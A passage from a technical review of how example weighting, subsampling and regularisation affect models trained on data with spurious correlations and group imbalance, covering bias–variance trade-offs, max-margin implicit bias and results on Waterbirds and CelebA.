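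The formula also depends only on the weights, not on the examples. As Elvira and colleagues point out, it gives the full nominal size after resampling, even if every draw is a copy of the same example. By this measure, weighted sampling therefore appears to cause no loss of effective sample size, even though it repeats examples.

### Weaker weights for a lower average loss

If large weights add noise, smaller ones might give a better model even though they leave some of the imbalance in place. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) work this out for a linear regression with two groups in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*. The groups have the same slopes but different intercepts, a₁ and a₀. The d features are independent and standard normal, and the noise has variance σ². Group 1 makes up a share p_train of the training data and p_test of the test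 data.

Each example in group 1 has weight p/p_train, and each example in group 0 has weight (1 − p)/(1 − p_train), so p is group 1's share of the total weight. The usual choice is p = p_test. For large n, the expected squared error on the test data is approximately σ² plus two terms:

bias term = [p_test · (1 − p)² + (1 − p_test) · p²] · (a₁ − a₀)²
variance term = σ² · [p²/p_train + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_train)] · (d + 1)/n

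The bias term arises because the model does not take group as an input, so it fits one intercept to both groups. The fitted intercept is about p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀, which differs from group 1's intercept by 1 − p times the gap between the two groups' intercepts, and from group 0's by p times that gap. In the variance term, the expression in square brackets is the mean squared weight, so the term equals σ²(d + 1)/n_eff.

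The bias term is lowest at p = p_test and the variance term at p = p_train. Their sum is lowest in between, at

p* = (p_test + η · p_train) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / [n · (a₁ − a₀)² · p_train · (1 − p_train)]

η is the size of the noise in the fitted coefficients relative to the error caused by a badly placed intercept. It grows as the number of coefficients increases or the minority group gets rarer, and it shrinks with more data or a wider gap between the groups.

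Suppose the noise variance is 1, the model has 50 coefficients including the intercept, n = 500, the intercepts differ by 1, p_train = 0.1 and p_test = 0.5. Then η = 50/(500 × 0.09) ≈ 1.11 and p* ≈ 0.29. A minority example should count 3.7 times as much as a majority example, rather than nine times as much, as it does under the usual weights. The next table gives the error above the noise variance for three choices of p.

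| Minority share of weight | Bias term | Variance term | Average error | Minority error | Majority error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 (no weighting) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 0.29 (p*) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 (usual weights) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In this case the usual weights give a slightly higher average error than no weights. With 5,000 examples p* would be 0.46, and with 50,000 it would be almost exactly 0.5, so the usual weights approach the best choice as the dataset grows.

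The regression contains no spurious feature. Its weights affect only how closely one intercept fits each of two groups, so the regression shows how noise changes the best weights but not how noise changes a model's reliance on a background. With 50 coefficients and an effective sample size of 180, the true variance under the usual weights would also be somewhat higher than the approximation gives.

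### Learning the weights from held-out data

No such formula exists for a real dataset, so Holstege and colleagues search for the best group weights numerically:

1. Set aside part of the data, and start from the usual weights.
2. Fit the model to the remaining data with the current weights.
3. Measure its loss on the held-out data, using the usual weights.
4. Calculate how a small change in each group's weight would change that loss, adjust the weights to lower it, and return to step 2.

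The procedure keeps the weights that gave the lowest held-out loss. Step 3 can use the usual weights and still give an unbiased estimate because the model was not fitted to the held-out examples. Step 4 uses the implicit function theorem to compute how a weight affects the fitted parameters without going back through all of training. With four groups, only three weights are free, which limits how much the search can overfit the held-out data.

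The researchers added this search to five existing methods, retraining only the last layer of a fine-tuned network each time. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradiction". The table shows worst-group accuracy (%), first with standard weights and then with learned weights, averaged over five runs.

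| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted loss | 82.6 → 85.4 | 85.7 → 87.0 | 72.1 → 76.1 |
| Subsampling | 81.9 → 85.5 | 87.6 → 83.3 | 73.1 → 74.2 |
| Average of several subsampled models | 82.3 → 84.0 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 78.2 → 79.7 |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 84.3 → 88.5 | 85.3 → 89.7 | 75.7 → 76.4 |
| Raising the weight of an earlier model's errors | 79.3 → 84.9 | 79.2 → 75.6 | 72.4 → 76.2 |

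For the first three methods, the search minimised the average loss with all groups counted equally, so any gain in worst-group accuracy was a side effect. On the measure each search targeted, 12 of the 15 comparisons showed a significant improvement at the 10% level and eight at the 5% level, but only five showed a gain of more than one percentage point. The two clear losses in the table are both on CelebA. Subsampling kept its average accuracy there but lost four percentage points in worst-group accuracy. In the last row, the search did not improve the result even on the held-out data.

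The gains were most consistent on Waterbirds, the smallest dataset, as the theory predicts. The researchers repeated the weighted-loss comparison on fractions of CelebA to test the effect of size directly. The benefit peaked at about 10% of the data and was smaller at 5%, probably because the held-out set had become too small to guide the search.

Other methods learn a weight for each example. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, raise an example's weight if doing so would lower the loss of the worst-performing groups in a small set of examples whose groups are known. Their estimate of this effect includes the curvature of the training loss, which approximations that need less computation leave out. Worst-group accuracy was on average one percentage point higher than with the best earlier method that used as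 many group labels.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that such weights averaged 6.32 and 10.19 in the two minority groups of Waterbirds, whereas uniform group weights would be 6.5 and 21.4. Within one of these groups, waterbirds on land, the middle half of the weights ranged from 0.91 to 16.07. For given group averages, variation within groups always lowers the effective sample size, so it helps only if it favours more informative examples enough to make up for that loss.

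### Stronger weights for equal errors

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study two classes of unequal size, with no spurious attribute. The inputs are the d features that reach a network's last layer, and each class follows a spherical normal distribution, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. They train a linear model with an intercept on n examples, using squared loss with weight 1 for the majority class and ρ for the minority. They let d and n grow together, keeping the ratio δ = d/n, the number of parameters per example, fixed.

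If the minority class has a share π of the data, the two classes have equal error rates when

ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second corrects for limited data. With a 20% minority and 0.2 parameters per example, the weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7, rather than the usual 4. At 0.3 parameters per example, it is 13. Once δ reaches 2π, which is 0.4 in this example, no weight equalises the errors, and the minority class has the higher error however heavily it is weighted.

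The formula simplifies to

ρ = (majority examples − d/2) / (minority examples − d/2)

With 1,000 examples and 200 features, this is (800 − 100)/(200 − 100) = 7. The formula subtracts d/2 because of overfitting. Least squares chooses the intercept so that the weighted errors of the two classes cancel on the training data, but a fitted model's errors are smaller on its training examples than on new ones. The total reduction depends on the number of features, and at the equal-error solution each class accounts for half of it. That half cuts each training error to 50% of its size on new data when spread over the 200 minority examples, but only to 87.5% when spread over the 800 majority examples. The minority class therefore affects the intercept as if it had 100 examples and the majority as if it had 700, so the minority class needs a weight of 7 to compensate.

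Subsampling also equalises the errors, but it leaves only 2πn examples, which raises the number of parameters per example from δ to δ/(2π), here 0.5. If μ has length 2, both classes have an error rate of 9.1%, compared with 5.5% under a weight of 7. The difference disappears as δ approaches zero. It is also less clear on the benchmarks above, where subsampling with standard weights came within a point of the weighted loss on Waterbirds and beat it on CelebA and MultiNLI.

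To test the formula, Stromberg and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 network and retrained its last layer on small samples. One task was to recognise straight hair, which appears in 21% of the CelebA images. The other was to tell airplanes from trucks in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with airplanes making up 9% of the data. Most of the network's features carried little information, so the researchers set d to the number of principal components that captured 99% of the variance, which was only three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10.

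With 20 examples, the formula then gives a weight of 5.3 for CelebA, where the ratio of class sizes is 3.8, and 21.5 for CIFAR-10, where the ratio is 10.1. In both tasks the larger weight reduced the worst-class error. But a CIFAR-10 sample of 20 contains only one or two airplanes, so those results were very noisy. With 1,000 CelebA examples, the formula gives nearly the same weight as the ratio of class sizes, and neither weight was the best in practice. The researchers suspect this is because the retraining and test data differed slightly or the network generalised poorly. They also regard their way of counting d as a rough heuristic.

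### Average loss against worst-class error

The two results use different models, but they disagree mainly because their goals differ. Solving the equations of Stromberg and colleagues for several weights shows both effects in one setting. The table again uses a 20% minority, 0.2 parameters per example and a μ of length 2. The last column counts the classes equally.

| Minority weight | Minority error | Majority error | Average of the two |
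| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.4% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 2.5 | 6.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 4 (ratio of class sizes) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 7 (equal errors) | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The average error is lowest at a weight of about 2.5, below the usual ratio, as in the regression of Holstege and colleagues. Near the point where the two classes have equal errors, moving the intercept slightly lowers one class's error by about as much as it raises the other's, so the average hardly changes. A larger weight also makes the slopes noisier, which raises the error of both classes. A weight somewhat below the usual ratio therefore gives a lower average error by reducing this noise, even though it leaves the intercept slightly misplaced.

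The change of goal has the same effect in the regression. The minority error was 0.64 at p* and 0.53 at the usual weights. For the worse-off group, the usual weights are the best choice in the regression, whereas in the classification model they are too weak. The difference arises because the large-sample approximation used for the regression leaves out how overfitting shrinks the training errors of heavily weighted examples.

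The table also suggests that equalising the errors can do more harm than good. Stromberg and colleagues describe a weight of 7 as having a strong advantage over 4 in this case, but by their own equations it lowers the minority error by only about 0.1 percentage points and raises the majority error by 1.4. Their proof that the equal-error weight minimises the worst-class error assumes that increasing a class's weight always lowers that class's error. Here, however, the minority error almost stops falling once the weight reaches 6, and it is higher at 10 than at 7.

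### A penalty on differences between attribute values

Instead of changing the weights, Makar and colleagues keep them and restrict what the model can learn. They divide the network into a representation φ(x), its internal summary of the input, and a final classifier h. Training minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ(x) given a = 0, φ(x) given a = 1)

The first part is the weighted loss. The second part penalises differences between the representations of images with different attribute values, and α sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty measures these differences with the MMD, which compares the similarity of pairs of examples that share an attribute value with the similarity of pairs that don't. The MMD also uses the balancing weights.

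Under Q, the best predictor uses only the core part, which is independent of the attribute, so requiring the representations to match does not rule that predictor out. Without the weights, this requirement would rule it out, just as demographic parity does when the label and attribute are correlated. An unweighted penalty provably forces a choice between accuracy and invariance.

With unlimited data, the penalty is unnecessary in this setting because the weighted loss alone gives the same predictor. Its benefit in a small sample is clearest for a linear model with coefficients β. Let Δ be the difference between the average inputs for the two attribute values under Q. The model's average output then differs by β·Δ between the two values. If the penalty keeps the MMD below τ, the part of β along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. In Waterbirds, this is roughly the part that distinguishes the average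 water and land scenes.

A smaller set of possible models leaves less room for chance patterns. Makar and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a set of models can fit random labels. If β has length at most A, and inputs have size at most B⊥ along Δ and B∥ in all other directions, their upper bounds are

without the penalty: A · √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n
with the penalty: (A · B∥ + τ · B⊥/‖Δ‖) / √n

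If B⊥ is three times B∥ and τ is zero, the penalty shrinks the bound by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2, as much as ten times the data would. These are upper bounds, so the actual benefit may be smaller. For weighted data, the main term in the bound on the gap between training loss and loss under Q is proportional to the square root of the ratio of complexity to effective sample size. The penalty lowers the complexity but does not increase the effective sample size.

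It also acts on small coefficients that hardly affect the average loss. The researchers prove that if the representation determines the label, the MMD under Q is at most τ, and the MMD compares a rich enough set of functions, then no correlation shift can raise the loss by more than 2τ above its value under Q.

Because a network can overfit the penalty itself, trained models are chosen in two steps. The first is to measure the weighted MMD on held-out data and discard every model for which it differs significantly from zero. The second is to pick the best-performing model from the rest.

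They tested the method on their own version of Waterbirds, with gulls and warblers and 1% of the labels flipped, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Even when the training data were already balanced, with no correlation to remove, networks with the penalty outperformed those with only a standard penalty on large coefficients. This result is the most direct support for the variance argument, but it depended on hand-picked backgrounds. With the full set of scenes, the methods did about equally well. When 90% of the training birds had the matching background, the weighted penalty did best, especially on test data far from the training correlation. Most of that gain came from including the weights during training.

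For a closer comparison, the table adds the chest X-ray networks with a penalty to the two compared earlier. It reports the same ranking score, with standard errors over five runs.

| Training | Test data with the same correlation | Test data without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No weights, no penalty | 0.71 (0.063) | 0.62 (0.066) |
| Weights only | 0.86 (0.010) | 0.69 (0.019) |
| Unweighted penalty | 0.75 (0.033) | 0.70 (0.013) |
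| Unweighted penalty within each label | 0.73 (0.050) | 0.71 (0.024) |
| Weights and weighted penalty | 0.85 (0.007) | 0.75 (0.006) |

Adding the penalty to weighted training raised the score on uncorrelated data by 0.06 and barely lowered it on correlated data. Results on uncorrelated data also varied less from run to run, which is consistent with the penalty reducing variance. Applying the penalty within each label is valid in theory even without weights, but it requires comparing representations separately for each label. In a batch of 16 images with 10% positive labels, the comparison for the positive label would use only about two images.

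Even the best network scored 0.10 lower on data without the correlation between sex and diagnosis. The two scores would have matched if its predictions had been independent of sex among patients with the same diagnosis, so it was still using sex to some extent.

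## Why the weights stop mattering when a model fits every example

The theory so far assumes a model that cannot fit all its training examples. Lowering the loss on one group then raises it on another, and the weights determine the balance. A network with enough parameters can interpolate, meaning that it fits every training example. If every example has zero loss, the weighted total is zero whatever the weights are. Many models reach that minimum, some by using the bird and others by using the background and memorising the exceptions, so the result depends on which one the training algorithm finds.

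### Where gradient descent ends up

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a linear model with output θ·x and labels of +1 and −1, the margin of an example is its label times the output, which is positive when the prediction is right. The data are linearly separable if some θ gives every example a positive margin. Doubling such a θ doubles every margin and lowers the log loss, so no finite θ minimises the loss, and the parameters keep growing for as long as training continues.

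The predicted labels depend only on the direction of θ. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this direction converges to the max-margin classifier, the linear separator that is farthest from its nearest training point. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that the limit doesn't depend on the starting point, or on the step size if it is small enough.

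The proof rests on how log loss behaves when margins are large. The loss of an example with margin m is then close to e^(−m), so each step of weighted training moves θ in the direction

Σᵢ wᵢ · e^(−mᵢ) · yᵢxᵢ

Suppose θ has grown until a point near the boundary has margin 10 and a point twice as far away has margin 20. The factor e^(−m) is then about 22,000 times as large for the nearer point, whereas the largest and smallest balancing weights in Waterbirds differ by a factor of only 54. Since w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)), a weight of 14.7 is equivalent to subtracting 2.7 from the margin. That correction stays fixed while the margins grow without limit, so eventually only the points closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine its direction.

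A case with two points shows the weights losing their influence. Put a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1, give the positive one a weight of 9, and let the model's output be b + u·x. With e^(−m) as the loss, the total is

9 · e^(−(u + b)) + e^(−(u − b))

For any slope u, the loss is lowest at b = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10, which puts the boundary at x = −1.10/u. The weight therefore moves the boundary away from the positive example, but by less as u grows. Because u grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, the boundary is at x = −0.16 after about 1,000 steps and at −0.08 after a million. It approaches the midpoint, which is the boundary of the max-margin classifier without any weights.

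Convergence to the max-margin direction is just as slow in general. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to that direction usually falls in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

The result also follows without calculus. An example with weight 3 adds as much to the loss as three copies of it. The copies lie at the same point, so they do not change the smallest distance from any boundary to the data, and the max-margin classifier stays the same. Fractional weights reduce to this case, because multiplying all the weights by a common denominator makes them whole numbers and only rescales the steps. The same argument covers weighted sampling, which repeats examples. Only a weight of zero can change the limit, because it removes the example.

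### Other models and weights that change

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this directly for weights between 1/M and M, where M is any constant above 1. With the weights scaled to sum to one, the distance between the model's direction after t steps and the max-margin direction is at most a constant times

[ln n + D(p* ‖ w) + M] / (γ* · ln t)

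Here γ* is the largest achievable margin for a θ of length one, and p* gives each example's contribution to the max-margin solution, which is zero except for support vectors. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p* and the weights. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can affect how fast the model approaches the limit but not the limit itself. The bound is tighter when the large weights fall on examples near the boundary, and in a small experiment such weights sped up convergence.

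The weights still matter when only some of the data are separable. Xu and colleagues divide this case into a separable part and a remainder, and the weights determine the solution for the remainder however long training lasts. In the two-feature example from the earlier sections, examples with identical features have different labels, so no model can separate them and the reweighted minimiser stays the same.

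Xu and colleagues consider neural networks trained with a penalty on large parameters and let the penalty's strength shrink towards zero. The smallest margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, then approaches the largest value the network can achieve, however the training examples are weighted. This requires a network that separates the data and whose output scales with a power of its parameters, which rules out the constant terms that most networks include. The result is also weaker than the one for linear models, because two networks can have the same smallest margin and still disagree on new images.

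Some methods adjust the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 method, for example, raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that changing the weights does not help if each one settles at a positive value.

The argument is simplest for a linear model under squared loss. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to θ, and the example weights affect only the proportions. The total change in θ is therefore also a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such change fits every label, so all weighting schemes that reach zero training loss from the same starting point end at the same θ.

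Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model of 784 parameters trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and the worst-group method all converged to the same parameters. They extended the proof to wide neural networks trained with squared loss, where the difference between the weighted model and the ERM model shrinks to zero as the width grows. With log loss, their result for networks requires a small penalty on parameter size, because the approximation it relies on fails when the parameters grow without limit.

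The title of their paper is stronger than its theorems, which assume long training and networks so wide that the parameters barely move from their initial values. They acknowledge that weighted methods can beat ERM when training stops early.

### How long the effect lasts

Before most of these proofs existed, Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the linear theory described real networks. They trained 17 versions of a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each, and varied the ratio between the two classes' weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Each version trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, while they tracked the share of test images it labelled as dogs.

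The weights had a large effect on that share early in training. The effect faded over the following epochs, and by the end there was no clear relationship between the weights and the predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 versions gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with identical weights but different random starts. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks for each of the 17 versions, which removes some random variation.

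The weights may have had little effect in this test because the photographs are clear. When there is little doubt about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, class weights would hardly change the best prediction even with unlimited data. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment with 5% of the labels in each class flipped. This makes the right label uncertain, but the network can still fit every training example. The weights again had little effect. The results were similar with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, even though Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam need not lead to the same separator.

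These were class weights, and there was no spurious attribute. The weights still had an effect in some networks with a penalty on large parameters or with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. The next section discusses both methods further.

The effect of the example weights also took a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise sentence pairs with the same meaning. Predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, but people usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Many models in practical use have therefore stopped training while the example weights still affect their predictions.

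*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why weights help early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common classes apart by step 40, the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes apart only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all three distinctions together, finishing by about step 70.

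Their mathematical model of this uses squared loss and treats the network's internal representation of each training example as a set of free parameters. The time needed to learn a distinction is then inversely proportional to its strength in the matrix of training labels. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, the distinction between two common classes is √R times as strong as that between two rare ones, so the network learns it √R times as fast (about 3.2 times for R = 10). Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size cancel this difference.

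Weighted and unweighted training still reach the same fit, so the weights change the order of learning but not the result. The theoretical model treats the representations as free parameters, so it describes only the training examples, not what the network would do with new ones. It also doesn't include a spurious attribute.

### Larger models on CelebA and Waterbirds

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues studied the same question for groups instead of classes. They gave every group the same total weight and varied the size of the model. For CelebA, they trained a ResNet-10, a small image network, and made its layers up to 96 times as wide. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the resulting features, and trained a linear classifier on those combinations. They also built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points,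 90% of them from the majority groups.

| Data | Model with group weights | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of ERM, any size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% | above 50% |
| CelebA | large networks | 0% | above 60% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | about 44% |
| Waterbirds | large models | 0% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
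| Synthetic | best small model | not zero | 28.5% | above 48% |
| Synthetic | large models | 0% | about 55% | above 48% |

In the small models, weighting produced much lower worst-group error than ERM. This advantage almost or entirely disappeared in models large enough to fit every example. Unlike worst-group error, average error fell as the models grew, so choosing a model by average accuracy would have meant choosing one in which the weights no longer helped.

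The large models correctly classified every training example in the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, but had their highest error rates on new examples from those groups. Evidently, they had learned nothing from fitting the minority examples that helped them classify new ones.

The researchers used synthetic data to test why larger models had higher worst-group error. Large models still performed well on the majority groups and did worse only on the minority groups. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise, larger models had lower worst-group error. The same happened when the majority and minority groups were equal in size. Larger models had higher worst-group error only when the minority was small enough and the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones.

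### Fewer exceptions to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that requires the least memorisation. A model that follows the spurious feature has to memorise the examples in which that feature disagrees with the label, while one that follows the core feature has to memorise the examples in which noise makes the core feature misleading.

By a simplified count, the core features in the synthetic data together predict the wrong label 16% of the time, while the spurious features almost always predict the attribute correctly.

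| Feature the model follows | Exceptions among all 3,000 points | Exceptions after discarding down to 600 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | 300 | 300 |
| Core | about 480 | about 95 |

In the full dataset, the spurious feature leaves fewer exceptions to memorise than the core feature does. Weighting does not change either count, since an example with a weight of 5 is still one example. Subsampling keeps all 300 minority points and an equal number of majority points, so the spurious feature is wrong half the time and the core feature leaves far fewer exceptions.

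Sagawa and colleagues use a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and very many noise features to make "memorise" precise. The max-margin classifier is the model with the smallest sum of squared coefficients among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. When there are many more noise features than examples, each example has a nearly unique pattern of noise. Adjusting the coefficients to match that pattern raises that example's margin and hardly affects any other example, including new ones.

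Suppose that the core and spurious features leave an example's margin short by δ. If the noise features have a total variance of 1, making up the shortfall adds about δ² to the sum of squared coefficients. The best use of the features is therefore the one with the lowest total of δ² over all the examples. Applying this to the synthetic proportions gives:

| Features available | Smallest sum of squares, 3,000 points | Smallest sum of squares, 600 points |
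| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious and noise | 1,100 | 600 |
| Core and noise | 1,390 | 280 |
| All | 680 | 280 |

The ranking matches the simple count. The last row shows the actual max-margin classifier, which uses both features. With all 3,000 points, its coefficients are about 0.56 for the core feature and 0.68 for the spurious one, so the spurious feature usually determines the prediction when the two conflict. Its error on new examples is about 1% in the majority groups and 58% in the minority groups. The large models in the simulation levelled off at a similar minority-group error, around 55%. With 600 points, the coefficient of the spurious feature is zero and the error is 16% in every group.

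The paper's theorem covers two cases of this linear model. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, with high probability. With no noise features and unlimited data, the classifier that minimises the reweighted loss has a worst-group error below one quarter. The exact figure here is 16%, the error rate of the core feature alone, because the data satisfy the conditions for ignoring the spurious feature.

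The proof compares the same two strategies. The sum of squares grows with the number of minority examples for the best model that avoids the core feature, and with the size of the whole dataset for any model that avoids the spurious feature. The theorem guarantees its result only when there are at least 100 minority examples and 2,000 times as many majority examples, but the simulation shows the same failure at a ratio of nine to one.

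This explanation assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues note that in real data the core feature may instead be accurate but more complex, which could also make it harder for a model to use.

### Why discarding examples still works

If reweighting fails because the majority contributes too many exceptions, removing majority examples should help where weighting them down does not. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling CelebA and Waterbirds, keeping less than 5% of the images in each. After subsampling, increasing model size lowered both worst-group and average error.

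On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained with weights on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%, but both were well above the 4.6% of a large ERM network, so the improvement for blond men came with more errors overall.

Byrd and Lipton had found the same contrast with imbalanced classes. Discarding some images of cats or dogs had a lasting effect on their network's predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate for the missing images did not undo it.

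Discarding examples also shifts the max-margin boundary for a reason unrelated to memorisation. Suppose a single feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each class, centred at −4 for 1,000 majority examples and at +4 for 100 minority examples. The boundary lies halfway between the two closest opposing points. The most extreme of 1,000 draws is on average 3.24 from the centre and the most extreme of 100 is 2.51, so the closest points are at about −0.76 and 1.49, and the boundary is at 0.37 instead of zero. The larger class has more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller class. Repeating minority examples does not make their most extreme value any more extreme, but discarding 900 majority examples brings the boundary back to zero on average. Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that such tails help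 determine the worst-group accuracy of max-margin classifiers.

In Tan and colleagues' own tests on text, described earlier, repeating examples did nearly as well as discarding them. By the max-margin argument, repeating them should have had no effect. A likely explanation is that training stopped long before the models came close to the limit that the argument describes.

### When the core feature is perfect

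In the synthetic data, the core feature was so noisy that a model relying on it had to memorise hundreds of points. In Waterbirds, a model that recognised every bird would have nothing to memorise, so it seems the max-margin classifier should then ignore the background.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) consider the simplest case, in which a core feature c always equals the label and a spurious feature s usually does, so the data consist of only four distinct points. Any reliance on s brings the boundary closer to the minority points, where s differs from the label, so the max-margin classifier uses c alone, however rare those points are. Real models do rely on s, and Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

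Geometric skew arises because real core features consist of many numbers and vary from example to example. A larger dataset includes more hard examples, so giving every example a margin of 1 takes larger coefficients. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Because the minority groups contain fewer examples, fitting only them from the core features takes smaller coefficients than fitting the whole dataset. A model can therefore keep these coefficients smaller by using s to fit the majority and the core features to fit the minority.

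Let r be the length of the coefficient vector needed to fit the minority from the core features, divided by the length needed to fit everything. If s is +1 or −1 and is independent of the core features given the label, the coefficient v of the spurious feature in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, v is at least 0.6. Reversing s then lowers the margin of a majority example by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example that had a margin of 1. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and v cannot be positive. The weights do not appear in this formula because r depends on where the points are, not on how heavily each one is weighted.

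Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. In the four-point case with s right 90% of the time, let the model's output be u·c + v·s. With e^(−m) as the loss, the average is

0.9 · e^(−(u + v)) + 0.1 · e^(−(u − v))

For any u, this is lowest at v = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10, the same offset that a weight of 9 produced in the two-point example. As u grows, v matters less, but u grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

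Balancing weights do help here because they replace 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.5 and 0.5, so v stays at 0 throughout training if it starts there. Weights can therefore remove statistical skew even when the model fits every example, but they do not remove geometric skew.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical kind in networks by making two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one where it did not. They then repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the repeated data relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Since repeating an image ten times is equivalent to giving it a weight of 10, the experiment also shows that weights can have an effect over a realistic length of training.

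A model with fewer parameters than examples can still rely on a spurious feature, even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label. A second, spurious input agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. After 50,000 epochs of ERM, the model classified every training example correctly. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the spurious input agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

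The model's training loss was about one billionth, so it had trained long enough to fit the data. It fit the majority examples using the large spurious input and the minority examples using noise. Test accuracy was about 90% in the majority groups and 30% in the minority groups.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious input than on the perfect one when minority examples are rare enough, the spurious input is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. A large input needs only a small coefficient, so using it adds little to the coefficient norm, which the max-margin classifier minimises. The classifier must also memorise the minority examples, and this adds less to the norm as the number of noise inputs d grows. Adding up the noise patterns of the minority examples, each multiplied by its label, gives coefficients that raise the margins of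 those examples in proportion to d but change the margins of majority examples only by random amounts that grow with √d.

Whether the weights matter therefore depends on whether the model can separate the training data, and a single perfect feature is enough for that, even if the model has few parameters. In this example, ERM with unlimited data would ignore the spurious input, and no weights would be needed. With 1,000 examples, training with balancing weights eventually leads to the same max-margin classifier as training without weights. Subsampling leads to a different classifier that may rely less on the spurious input, although Puli and colleagues warn that a model is more likely to overfit the smaller dataset. They propose changing the loss instead, so that very large margins no longer lower it.

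## What restores the effect of the weights

When a model can fit every training example, its margins grow without limit, while a weight's influence on each margin stays fixed. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits its training data, stops that growth. Two modified losses instead let weights or group-specific factors keep their influence as the margins grow. Another approach refits only the last layer of the trained network to balanced data.

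### Stopping the margins from growing

An L2 penalty discourages large parameters by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the training loss. In the two-point example from the previous section, a positive example at x = 1 has weight 9, a negative one at x = −1 has weight 1, and the model's output is b + u·x. For a given slope u, the best intercept puts the boundary at −1.10/u and leaves a weighted loss of 6·e^(−u). If the penalty applies only to the slope, training minimises 6·e^(−u) + λu², which reaches its minimum at a finite u.

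| λ | Slope | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 0 |
| 0.0001 | 8.2 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 1.05 | −1.05 |

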